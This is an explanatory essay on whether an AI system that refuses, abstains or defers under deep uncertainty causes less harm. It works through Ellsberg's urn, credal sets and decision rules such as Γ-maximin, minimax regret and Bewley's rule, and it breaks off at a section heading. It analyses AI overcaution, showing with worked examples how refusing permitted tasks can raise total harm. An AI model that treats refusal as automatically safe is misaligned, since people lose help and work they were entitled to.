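# Does refusing to act under deep uncertainty make an AI system safer?

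## What does it mean to refuse under deep uncertainty?

Refusal here means any choice not to act or answer because of uncertainty. A program that reads X-rays can leave an image for a radiologist, a chatbot can decline to answer a medical question, and an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) can stop halfway through a job. Since at least 1970, computer scientists have studied classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that can reject an input. Philosophers and economists have argued for longer about what a sensible decision-maker does when it cannot put a number on a risk. Both lines of work bear on whether a system that holds back when unsure does less harm overall.

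Uncertainty is deep when the evidence does not single out one probability for the outcomes that matter. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable "risk" from uncertainty that no numerical probability can represent.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard illustration comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. His *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. Bet I pays $100 if it is red, and bet II pays $100 if it is black. Bet III pays $100 if it is red or yellow, and bet IV pays $100 if it is black or yellow.

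Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. The bets they choose have known chances of winning, 1/3 for red (I) and 2/3 for black or yellow (IV). The chance of black (II) could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red or yellow (III) anything from 1/3 to 1. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than black. Preferring IV to III requires black or yellow to be more probable than red or yellow, and therefore black to be more probable than red.

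The pattern also violates the "sure-thing principle" of Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms underpin the standard theory of choice. Under this principle, a payoff common to two options should not affect the choice between them, and yellow pays the same within each pair. Ellsberg found that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, kept their choices after reflecting on the conflict.

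Ellsberg's evidence was informal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the pattern as robust in many experimental subjects, though some experiments suggest that it is rarer than usually supposed. One explanation is that people suspect whoever offers a bet has rigged it, in which case a model with ordinary probabilities can reproduce their choices. This dispute about human psychology matters less for the design of an AI system than the difference in evidence. Someone who knows that a chance is 1/3 has more information than someone who knows only that it lies between 0 and 2/3, however people respond to that difference.

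### Two ways to represent it

A credal set is the set of probability distributions that an agent treats as compatible with its evidence. The credal set for the urn contains every distribution of the form (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) over red, black and yellow, with λ from 0 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one distribution. All the members give red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3, and a member who gives more to black gives correspondingly less to yellow.

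Representing uncertainty with a set of probabilities, called a credal set, can give an agent grounds to refuse a bet. Suppose an agent knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about the bias of another. If it uses a single probability of heads, it assigns 0.5 to both coins. If it uses a credal set, it assigns {0.5} to the fair coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 to the other. When one side of a bet has expected value e, the other side has −e, so an agent with a single probability finds at least one side acceptable at any odds. For an agent with a credal set, each side may have a negative expected value under some probability in the set, which gives it grounds to take neither.

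Defenders of single probabilities reply that 0.5 already expresses suspended judgement. They add that their theory does distinguish the two coins, since one more head hardly changes a belief based on a hundred tosses but greatly changes a belief about an untested coin. That is true, but it does not explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the fair coin.

The other representation is a distribution over probabilities, which expresses higher-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about which probability is right. *probly* (2026), which describes current methods in machine learning, treats credal sets and these second-order distributions as alternative outputs for the same kind of model. Unlike a credal set, a second-order distribution gives each possible probability a weight, so an agent could consider 30 black balls more plausible than 60 and revise the weights after each draw.

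However, averaging over the weights hides the uncertainty they represent. If each possible number of black balls from 0 to 60 has equal weight, the average chance of black is 30/90, the same as that of red, so an agent that uses only the average is indifferent between bets I and II. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make the same point with coins in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Complete ignorance of a coin's bias, modelled as equal weight on every bias, gives a 1/2 chance of heads, and so does certainty that the coin is fair. Higher-order uncertainty can trigger a refusal only if the system keeps the spread of the distribution and uses it.

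The weights also need a basis. Equal weights are not neutral, because equal weights on the possible edge lengths of a cube are unequal weights on its possible volumes. They are also an ambiguous sign of ignorance. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that a uniform second-order distribution is the same for an agent that knows nothing and for one that is certain its beliefs are uniformly distributed. It is hard to get the weights from data, because an ordinary training example pairs an input with one label, not a probability. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) cites proofs that no method can learn second-order probabilities from such examples without strong prior assumptions, and says that learning credal sets from them is difficult too. Credal sets also have the weakness that a far-fetched distribution, once included, counts as a full member.

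### Noise and ignorance

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, as with a coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, a person who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about a coin toss, but a dictionary removes the doubt. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) explains that in a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, the randomness within each distribution is aleatoric and the extent of the set is epistemic.

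The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty may be of no use to a system that must answer, but it matters when the system can refuse or delay, because it affects what a refusal can achieve. Deferring to an expert helps a lot with the Swahili question if the expert speaks Swahili, but it doesn't help with a coin toss. Some classifiers reflect this distinction in their output. They return one label when both kinds of uncertainty are low, several when the categories overlap, and none when the input resembles nothing in the training data.

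The boundary between noise and missing knowledge depends on what the system can observe. Two diseases may overlap too much to tell apart on one measurement but be easy to distinguish once a clinician adds another. The uncertainty is then noise for a program limited to the first measurement, but missing knowledge for the clinician who can take the second.

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this fails when the additional data come from the same source as the original data. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one region of inputs, A, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, B, every label equals the same hidden bit. A system that paused to gather more data from A would learn nothing about B. A single label from B would reveal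 all the others, so the system could resolve its uncertainty about B by asking someone who had seen that region. Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained networks, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the ignorance remains, in which case a refusal rule based on that measure would never trigger.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that these two categories have to cover too many distinct quantities. They start instead with a decision and a loss for each outcome, and define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve given its beliefs. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Two systems with the same beliefs but different stakes should therefore measure their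 uncertainty differently. The definition suits the question of refusal, which also depends on consequences. But expected loss is calculated from the system's own beliefs, which may be wrong, so judging a refusal requires looking at what happens to the case afterwards.

### Forms of refusal and their fallbacks

A predictor abstains when it gives no prediction or answer for an input. A machine that moves can stand still. An agent can stop partway through a task. A system can also ask a question and wait for the reply, or defer, which means passing the decision to a person or another system.

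Every form of refusal has a fallback, which is what happens to a case after the system refuses it. A person who gets no answer may find a better source, guess, or go without. A car that stops still occupies part of the road. An agent that quits while moving customer records may leave them split between two databases. If the system asks a question, answering it takes someone's time, and the answer may be wrong. If the system defers the case to a person, that person can also get it wrong.

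*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested quitting in language-model agents and found that it made them substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness. But it calls quitting a coarse mechanism compared with asking a clarifying question, which can resolve the ambiguity and let the task continue. Agents do ask such questions in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions between people and agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. These counts don't measure how much harm the pauses prevented.

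Developers have begun to account for the harms of refusal in their rules. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as an "automatically safe choice". It lists harms such as failing to provide useful information and leaving tasks undone. Claude should ask clarifying questions when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but should not check in needlessly on simple tasks. Two default rules aim to make refusals less harmful by having Claude tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. The document also describes pausing as a "null action" that is rarely harmful, but there it means a pause that Anthropic itself requests.

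### A test for total harm

A refusal can look successful and still do damage. Suppose, for illustration, that a system answers 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Its developers then let it abstain, and it abstains on 200 cases that contain 60 of the errors. Coverage, the share of cases it answers, falls from 100% to 80%. Selective risk, the error rate on the cases it answers, falls from 10% to 5%, because 40 errors remain among 800 answers. Selective risk is the same whatever happens in the other 200 cases, so it doesn't measure any harm caused by refusing them.

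If those 200 go to a human who errs on 35% of them, the human makes 70 errors. The system makes 40, so the total is 110, up from 100 before the system could abstain.

The general condition takes one step. Let n be the number of refused cases, r the error rate the system would have had on them, h the harm of an error, and f the average harm of the fallback per case. Acting on those cases would cause harm n × r × h. Refusing them causes n × f. The answered cases contribute the same amount either way, so refusal lowers total harm exactly when

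f < r × h.

In the example, r is 60/200, or 30%. If a human error does as much harm as a machine error, and the handover does no other harm, then handing over reduces harm only if the human errs on fewer than 30% of the 200 cases.

| Human error rate on the 200 cases | Human errors | Total errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 60 |
| 25% | 50 | 90 |
| 30% | 60 | 100 |
| 35% | 70 | 110 |

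The human's general record is a poor guide to how many errors they would make on the refused cases, since those are usually the hard ones. A radiologist might err on only 80 of the 1,000 cases, fewer than the system, but make 70 of those errors on the 200 refused cases. Deferring the 200 to that radiologist would increase total errors, though giving the radiologist all 1,000 would reduce them.

Besides errors, f includes harm from delay and the benefits people lose while they wait. Suppose the human errs on 25% of the 200 cases, which prevents ten errors, but each handover causes a delay that does a tenth as much harm as an error. Then f is 0.35 of an error, and refusal fails the test again. If errors differ in severity, the test uses the average harm the system would have done on the refused cases instead of r × h. Because the test adds harms together, a refusal can pass it and still shift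 harm from one group of people to another.

The term r is the hardest to measure because, in ordinary use, nobody sees the answers the system withheld. Developers can record those answers privately and check them later, or rely on the system's stated confidence. The second method requires the system to be calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Even a calibrated system may not be able to identify which cases to refuse. A system that gave 90% confidence to all 1,000 answers in the example would be perfectly calibrated, but it could do no better than refuse 200 at random. That would remove about 20 errors and leave selective risk at 10%.

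Calibration can also fail under distribution shift, when the data a system receives in use differs from the data it was trained or tested on. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare this to estimating a coin's bias from past tosses when someone may have swapped the coin.

Under deep uncertainty, r may have no single value. Suppose the evidence about an unfamiliar type of case is compatible with any system error rate from 10% to 50%, and the human still errs on 35%. On 200 such cases, the system would make between 20 and 100 errors, and the human would make 70. Refusing could therefore prevent up to 30 errors or add up to 50, depending on which probability in the credal set is right. The agent can't use the test to decide whether to refuse until it has a rule for choosing with a set of probabilities.

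## What do decision rules for sets of probabilities recommend?

An agent with a credal set has an expected value for each option under every distribution in the set. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, but this gives no answer when that option differs between distributions. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Some always select an option, while others only eliminate bad ones.

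The rules are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose a system can act on a request or refuse it. Acting gains 10 if it turns out harmless and loses 100 if it turns out harmful, and refusing yields 0. (The numbers are utilities, which measure how good or bad an outcome is.) The evidence shows only that the probability of harm, p, lies between 0.02 and 0.20. The expected value of acting is

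10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

This is 7.8 when p is 0.02 and −12 when p is 0.20. It reaches zero at p = 1/11, or about 0.09, so acting is better than refusing below that probability and worse above it. The credal set contains probabilities on both sides of 1/11.

In the formulas that follow, C is the credal set and V(a, P) is the expected value of option a under the distribution P.

### Choosing by the worst case

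Under Γ-maximin (pronounced "gamma-maximin"), the agent finds the lowest expected value that each option has anywhere in the credal set, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. In symbols, it chooses the a that maximises

min V(a, P) over all P in C.

Γ-maximin recommends refusing because the lowest value of acting is −12, while refusing always yields 0. Some formal designs for learning agents that ask a mentor for help use the same kind of worst-case reasoning.

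Γ-maximin reproduces the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. A bet on black might have no chance of winning, so its worst expected payoff is $0, against $33 for a bet on red. The worst expected payoff of a bet on red or yellow is $33, against $67 for black or yellow. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms that weaken Savage's sure-thing principle and add uncertainty aversion. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) explains that an agent that is indifferent between two gambles may then prefer a mixture of them, because each gamble does well where the other does badly, so the mixture has a better worst case.

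The obvious objection is that the rule is too pessimistic. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, call the approach "almost paranoid" on one reading, because the agent behaves as if nature would choose the worst probability for it. In the example, only the upper end of the range affects the choice. The rule would recommend the same action if the lower end fell from 0.02 to 0.0001, or if ninety-nine experts out of a hundred put p at 0.02 and only one put it at 0.20.

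Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the set in the axiomatic model need not contain every probability the evidence allows. Theorists infer the set from an agent's choices, so it reflects the agent's attitude as well as its information, and a bolder agent has a smaller set. This is a good defence of the model as a description of people, but it helps a system's designer much less, because someone still has to decide whether 0.20 belongs in the set, and that decision determines whether the system refuses.

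Seamus Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* raises a different problem, which pessimism does not excuse. Suppose there are two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The second pays a penny for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. Γ-maximin selects the second bet because its worst case is a penny, while the first bet's worst case is nothing, since the coin might never land heads. If the coin is fair, though, the first bet is worth 50p and the second about 1.1p. The rule then gives up nearly all the value of the first bet to gain a penny in the extreme case where the coin never lands heads.

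Weakening the sure-thing principle has a drawback too, which Bradley illustrates with a die and the same kind of coin. Option c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and option d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. Γ-maximin selects d because its worst case is £2 rather than nothing. Suppose a fair die then decides whether the choice counts. On an odd roll, the agent gets the option it chose. On an even roll, it gets £6 if the coin lands tails and nothing otherwise, whatever it chose. Averaged over the die, c is worth £5 on heads and £3 on tails, while d is worth £1 on heads and £7 on tails. Γ-maximin now selects c, although the only change is the chance of a payment that the agent cannot affect. Such reversals cause more trouble when an agent makes several decisions in a row.

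### Choosing by regret

Refusing can also turn out to be a mistake, and Γ-maximin gives no weight to the benefit it forgoes. Minimax regret does. The regret of an option under a distribution is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option under the same distribution. The agent chooses the a that minimises

max [V(best option, P) − V(a, P)] over all P in C.

Acting is 12 worse than refusing if p is 0.20, and refusing is 7.8 worse than acting if p is 0.02. Refusing has the smaller maximum regret, so minimax regret also recommends it here.

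The two rules can disagree when refusing does harm. Suppose that refusing yields −c. Acting can then beat refusing by at most 7.8 + c, and refusing can beat acting by at most 12 − c. Minimax regret recommends acting when the first quantity is larger, which means when c exceeds 2.1. Γ-maximin, which compares worst cases, recommends acting only when c exceeds 12. If refusing yields −5, say because a user loses half a day finding help elsewhere, minimax regret recommends acting and Γ-maximin still recommends refusing.

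### Eliminating options

In *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) call Γ-maximin "indecision-resistant" because it always ranks the options. They contrast it with "indecision-prone" rules, which may leave more than one option to choose from. Three of the indecision-prone rules are relevant here.

Interval dominance eliminates an option if its highest expected value is below some other option's lowest. Formally, it eliminates option a if min V(b, P) > max V(a, P) for some option b.

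Maximality eliminates an option a if some other option b is better under every distribution P in the set C, meaning that V(b, P) > V(a, P).

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed E-admissibility, which keeps an option a only if it is best under at least one distribution P in C, meaning that V(a, P) ≥ V(b, P) for every available b.

All three rules permit both acting and refusing in the example. The value of acting ranges from −12 to 7.8 and the value of refusing is 0, so neither option dominates by intervals. Acting is best if p is 0.02 and refusing is best if p is 0.20, so neither is better under every distribution and both are E-admissible.

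Interval dominance is easy to apply but can miss a clear case for acting. Suppose that after the system refuses, the user goes ahead without help, gaining 5 if the task is harmless and losing 90 if it is harmful. The expected value of refusing is then 5 − 95p, which ranges from 3.1 down to −14. This overlaps with the interval for acting, so interval dominance permits both. But acting is better by 5 − 15p, which is positive for every p in the credal set. Comparing the two intervals doesn't show that both options do badly when p is high. Kikuti and colleagues point out the same defect. Maximality eliminates refusal because it compares the options one distribution at a time.

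Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, first removes options that some alternative beats or equals in every possible state, then proves that every remaining E-admissible option is also maximal and every maximal option survives interval dominance. An option that Γ-maximin selects is always maximal, but it may not be E-admissible. With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility give the same result. Neither rule is very hard to compute. For n options, maximality requires solving at most n² − n optimisation problems, and Kikuti and colleagues give a method for E-admissibility that requires solving n.

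An advantage of these rules over Γ-maximin is that the set of permitted options shrinks as the credal set does. If evidence narrows the range of p to between 0.02 and 0.08, acting is worth at least 1.2 and the rules eliminate refusal. If the range is instead between 0.10 and 0.20, acting is worth at most −1 and they eliminate acting. Gathering information helps when it moves the whole range to one side of 1/11.

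While the range still extends both above and below 1/11, the options are incomparable, and a rule that permits both gives no more reason to refuse than to act. A system that refuses whenever its options are incomparable has added a tie-breaker, which needs its own justification.

Levi proposed a tie-breaker in which the agent first discards options that are not E-admissible, then picks the remaining one with the best worst case. In the example this leads to refusal. But Bradley shows that the combination can behave strangely. Suppose, with the coin of unknown bias, that the safe option pays £3 for certain and a gamble pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. Both are E-admissible, and the agent takes the safe £3 because its worst case is better. Then a second gamble is added, which loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails. Whatever the bias, at least one of the gambles has an expected value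 above £3, so the safe option is no longer E-admissible. The agent now takes the first gamble, because its worst case is £0 and the second gamble's is −£1. Adding an option that the agent doesn't take has moved it from the safe option to a risky one.

### Keeping the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, completed the comparison in another way. He dropped the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options and added an assumption of inertia: the agent keeps the status quo, s, unless it prefers an alternative. It prefers a to s only if

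V(a, P) > V(s, P) for every P in C.

The rule has some intuitive appeal, because an agent that cannot tell whether a change would be an improvement has no clear reason to make it. Its recommendations can also change with evidence, since a narrower credal set makes more alternatives clearly better or clearly worse than the status quo. However, *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* notes that the rule does not determine which alternative to choose when several beat the status quo and none of them beats the rest.

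The larger difficulty is that someone has to specify the status quo, and the advice can reverse depending on that choice even when the probabilities and payoffs are the same. If the system has not begun the task, the status quo is refusing, so the system refuses because acting is not better under every distribution. If it is already carrying out the task when it discovers that p lies between 0.02 and 0.20, the status quo is continuing, so it continues because stopping is not better under every distribution either.

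Greater uncertainty can make this worse. Suppose the system is already acting and p ranges from 0.05 to 0.99. Continuing is worth 4.5 if p is 0.05 and −98.9 if p is 0.99. Bewley's rule still recommends continuing, because continuing is better for some values of p in the credal set. The rule is therefore reckless once a task is under way, even though it is cautious about starting one.

Gilboa and Marinacci think that keeping the status quo may describe organisations reasonably well, but note that many people consider it less than rational. A designer could try to make the rule work by stipulating that refusal always counts as the status quo, even halfway through a task. The law has a precedent for such a default, which Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) use as an analogy in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable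 doubt to convict, so when the evidence is inconclusive, the verdict defaults to "not guilty". Civil courts have no such obvious default and must still decide between the parties.

The default of acquittal in criminal trials rests on a judgement that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, not on what was happening before the trial. A default of refusal similarly requires judging that wrongly refusing does less damage than wrongly acting. That may hold when an AI system is asked to delete a database, but not when it is asked for advice during a medical emergency.

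In the same paper, Gilboa and colleagues connect Bewley's rule with Γ-maximin by distinguishing two kinds of choice. An agent can convince others that the first kind is right, while others can't convince the agent that the second kind is wrong. Bewley's rule, which requires all the distributions in a set to agree, represents the first kind, and Γ-maximin over the same set represents the second. The distributions often disagree, but the agent has to decide eventually, so Γ-maximin settles the choices that Bewley's rule leaves open.

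In the common case where one option has a certain payoff, the two rules give almost the same advice. Γ-maximin favours the uncertain option only when its worst expected value is higher than that payoff, which means that it is better under every distribution. Γ-maximin therefore works like Bewley's rule with the certain option as the status quo. It recommended refusal in the main example because refusing had a certain payoff of 0. If continuing instead had a certain payoff of −1 and stopping could be worth anything from −20 to 5, Γ-maximin would recommend continuing. The advantage it gives to certain payoffs supports refusal only when the consequences of refusing are well understood.

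### Weighting the probabilities

An agent with higher-order uncertainty has a range of probabilities and a weight on each. The simplest rule is to use their weighted mean as the probability of harm. The agent acts if that mean is below 1/11 and refuses if it is above. Equal weight on every p from 0.02 to 0.20 gives a mean of 0.11, so acting is worth −2.1. Suppose instead that the agent consults two experts, and gives a weight of 0.8 to the one who says 0.02 and 0.2 to the one who says 0.20. The mean is then 0.056, and acting is worth 3.84.

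As with Ellsberg's urn, averaging hides the spread of the probabilities. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that does not. The agent first works out the expected value of an option under each distribution. It then passes each result through an increasing function φ and averages the outputs using its weights, μ. It chooses the a that maximises

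the μ-weighted average of φ(V(a, P)).

If φ is a straight line, the rule simply averages the expected values. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as values rise, a shortfall in expected value under one distribution counts for more than an equal gain under another, so the agent is averse to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues derive a special case, φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), in which the constant α measures the strength of the aversion.

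The agent with two experts shows how this works. Acting is worth 7.8 with weight 0.8 and −12 with weight 0.2. To compare acting with a fixed payoff, one can calculate the certain amount that the agent would consider equally good:

−(1/α) × ln(0.8e^(−7.8α) + 0.2e^(12α)).

With α = 0.05 the value is about 2.0, so the agent acts. With α = 0.1 it is about −0.3, so the agent refuses by a narrow margin. With α = 0.2 it is about −4.3. As α grows, the value approaches −12, the worst case that Γ-maximin uses.

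The smooth model's main advantage is that it separates information from attitude. In the Γ-maximin model, a wide set may mean that an agent knows little or that it is very cautious, and the set alone doesn't show which. In the smooth model, the weights μ represent what the agent believes and φ represents how much it dislikes not knowing. A developer whose system refuses too often could at least ask whether to change μ or φ.

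The economist Larry Epstein questioned the separation in 2010, using thought experiments like Ellsberg's to argue that the model runs into difficulty. Its inventors replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the model handles his cases naturally, and that the cases show its strengths compared with Γ-maximin. Another worry is that the original axioms include preferences over bets on which probability distribution is right, and such bets are hard to settle in practice. Denti and Pomatto's *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (2022) provides a foundation that starts from preferences over ordinary options, for the special case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true probabilities.

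That assumption fits a system that handles thousands of similar requests better than one that faces a single unfamiliar case, where the weights are also hardest to justify. The smooth model gives a precise answer, but here that answer depends on an α between 0.05 and 0.1 and on how much the agent trusts each expert.

### When refusing is costly

So far, refusing has mostly yielded 0. The table shows what happens when it yields −5 or −15 instead, with the payoffs of acting unchanged.

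| Rule | Refusing yields 0 | Refusing yields −5 | Refusing yields −15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Refuse | Refuse | Act |
| Minimax regret | Refuse | Act | Act |
| Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | Either | Either | Act |
| Bewley's rule, refusing as status quo | Refuse | Refuse | Act |
| Bewley's rule, acting as status quo | Act | Act | Act |
| Averaging, equal weights | Refuse | Act | Act |
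| Averaging, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Act | Act | Act |
| Smooth model, same weights, α = 0.2 | Refuse | Act | Act |

When the fallback is worth −15, every rule recommends acting, because acting is worth at least −12 under every distribution in the credal set. The value of the fallback has changed, but the agent's uncertainty about p and the possible loss of 100 are the same as before. A system that refused whenever its uncertainty about harm passed a fixed threshold would refuse in all three columns, even though no rule supports refusing in the last one.

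The disagreements in the middle column are as much about values as logic. Γ-maximin protects against the case where p is 0.20. Minimax regret also counts the 12.8 that refusing would forgo if p were 0.02. A hospital and an online shop could reasonably choose different rules, but each would need to estimate what it would lose by refusing.

### More than two options

An AI system can often act in more than one way, and decision rules that agree when the only choice is to act or refuse can differ when there are more options. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a simple case in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. There are two possible states, and the probability of the first lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Option f yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and option g yields the reverse. Option h yields 0.4 in either state, much like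 a refusal with a safe fallback.

Γ-maximin selects h, because its worst expected value is higher than the 0.25 of f and g. Maximality permits all three options, since none of them beats another under every distribution. E-admissibility permits f and g but eliminates h. Whatever the probability of the first state, either f or g has an expected value of at least 0.5, so h is never the best option. Pairwise comparisons can't show this, because h beats f under some distributions and g under others.

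E-admissibility rejects h, the safe 0.4, because one of the two gambles is better, even though the agent can't tell which. This is less perverse than it may seem, because the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between f and g. The toss is worth 0.5 whatever the probability of the first state. Once the toss counts as an option, maximality also eliminates h, and Γ-maximin selects the toss. The statistician Peter Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when the agent can mix its options freely and the credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues show that the two rules can disagree when the set is not closed. In their example, adding one boundary distribution makes an option E-admissible without changing which options maximality permits. The coin toss matters more in practice, because the agent can rarely tell from evidence whether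 a credal set includes a particular boundary point.

Bradley defends maximality with an example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One gains £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, and the other does the reverse. E-admissibility permits declining to bet when only one bet is offered, but forbids it when both are. Bradley objects that an option acceptable in each of two menus should remain acceptable in the combined menu. He also doubts that the merits of choosing between the bets at random should count against an option if randomising is not on the menu. That is fair where randomising is unacceptable, as it might be between two treatments for a patient. In most other settings, a program can easily randomise, so that option is available.

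The same bets raise a problem for minimax regret, which recommends each bet when it is the only one available but neither when both are. If only the bet on heads is available, the largest regret is £5 for betting and £10 for abstaining, so the rule recommends betting. The same is true of the bet on tails. When both are available, each bet has a largest regret of £15, because it can lose £5 while the other gains £10. Not betting still has a largest regret of £10, so the rule recommends refusing both bets.

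Bradley concludes that every rule more selective than maximality has some flaw, and that maximality gives only a necessary condition for a good choice. So an agent deciding whether to act or refuse should not choose either option if the other is better under every distribution in the set. This requirement is weak, but a system with a fixed threshold for refusal can easily violate it.

### Does precaution condemn refusal too?

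In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to the strong precautionary principle, under which regulators should forbid an activity that may cause serious harm even if the evidence of harm is uncertain. He argued that this principle condemns regulation as well, because forbidding something can also cause serious harm. A drug agency that demands more tests may keep a dangerous medicine off the market, but it also keeps a useful one from patients who need it now. If the agency must avoid any step that might cause deaths, it can neither approve the drug nor delay it.

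The running example has the same structure when refusing yields −15. Acting might lose 100 and refusing certainly loses 15, so a rule that forbids every harmful option forbids both. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give guidance partly because people notice losses from a new activity more readily than benefits they never received, and because they treat the existing situation as the baseline. Someone who judges an AI system by its selective risk alone similarly overlooks the losses from refusing.

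The best reply is that precaution can be a way of comparing options instead of a veto. Γ-maximin ranks every option by its lowest expected value across the set of probabilities. It recommends refusing when refusal yields 0 and acting when refusal yields −15, and it never rules out both. The philosopher Daniel Steel defended precaution along similar lines in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it because of the harm it may cause. Sunstein himself accepted a limited form of worst-case reasoning for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider the downsides of the precautions.

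This reply answers the charge of paralysis, but it means that precaution depends on knowing how badly a refusal can turn out. Suppose the value of the fallback is also uncertain. If its expected value lies between −10 and 0, Γ-maximin recommends refusing, because the lowest expected value of acting is −12. If the fallback's expected value could be as low as −20, Γ-maximin recommends acting.

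## Does refusing pay off over a series of decisions?

The rules in the previous section treat every choice as if it were the only one. An AI system can often return to a request it refused, and it will handle many other requests, both of which change the value of refusing.

### The value of waiting

The best argument for holding back comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) consider choices such as whether to develop a stretch of wilderness. Development is permanent, but people who preserve the land can still develop it next year. If they will know more by then about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has extra value because they can use what they learn. Economists call this quasi-option value, or often just option value, and an agent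 can benefit from it without disliking risk.

With the payoffs from the previous section, acting gains 10 if the task is harmless and loses 100 if it is harmful. Suppose for now that the chance of harm is exactly 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and refusing for good is worth 0. Now suppose the system can pause to find out for certain whether the task is harmful, and that pausing reduces its payoff by 2. Nine times in ten it learns that the task is harmless and gains 10 by acting. Otherwise it does nothing. Pausing is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.

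Waiting can be right even when acting at once looks good. If the chance of harm were 0.05, acting at once would be worth 4.5, but waiting and learning the truth would be worth 7.5.

The argument also holds under deep uncertainty, because the system doesn't need to know the probability of harm, p, to tell that waiting is a good choice. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 2, or 8 − 10p. When p could be anything from 0.02 to 0.20, this is at least 6, so waiting beats refusing permanently under every distribution in the credal set. Acting at once is worth 10 − 110p, which equals the value of waiting when p is 0.02 and is lower everywhere else in the range.

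But waiting only helps if the system learns something from it. The OECD says in its treatment of cost-benefit analysis that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the system loses 2 by waiting and learns nothing, acting is still worth −1, so it refuses and ends up with −2 instead of the 0 it would have got by refusing immediately. This can easily happen, for instance when the system gathers more data of a kind it already has, or when harm only becomes visible once it acts. Partial information is worth something in between. Suppose a check catches 80% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On average, the system gains 8.1 from the harmless tasks that pass and loses 2 from the harmful ones the check misses. Subtracting the 2 lost by waiting leaves 4.1.

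The opportunity to act also has to last. If the task is useless by the time the answer arrives, waiting is worth −2. If the opportunity survives the wait with probability s, waiting is worth 9s − 2, so it beats refusing at once only when s is above 2/9. The OECD notes that irreversibility can affect benefits as well as costs, and waiting can also do permanent damage. Suppose a patient gets worse while the system checks its answer, which lowers the value of waiting by 15. Waiting is then worth −8, which is worse than acting at once, at −1.

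So the option value of a refusal depends on what follows it. A clarifying question has option value if the reply is informative and comes in time, but a refusal that ends the conversation has none unless the user takes the request to someone who can find out more.

### When information leads to refusal

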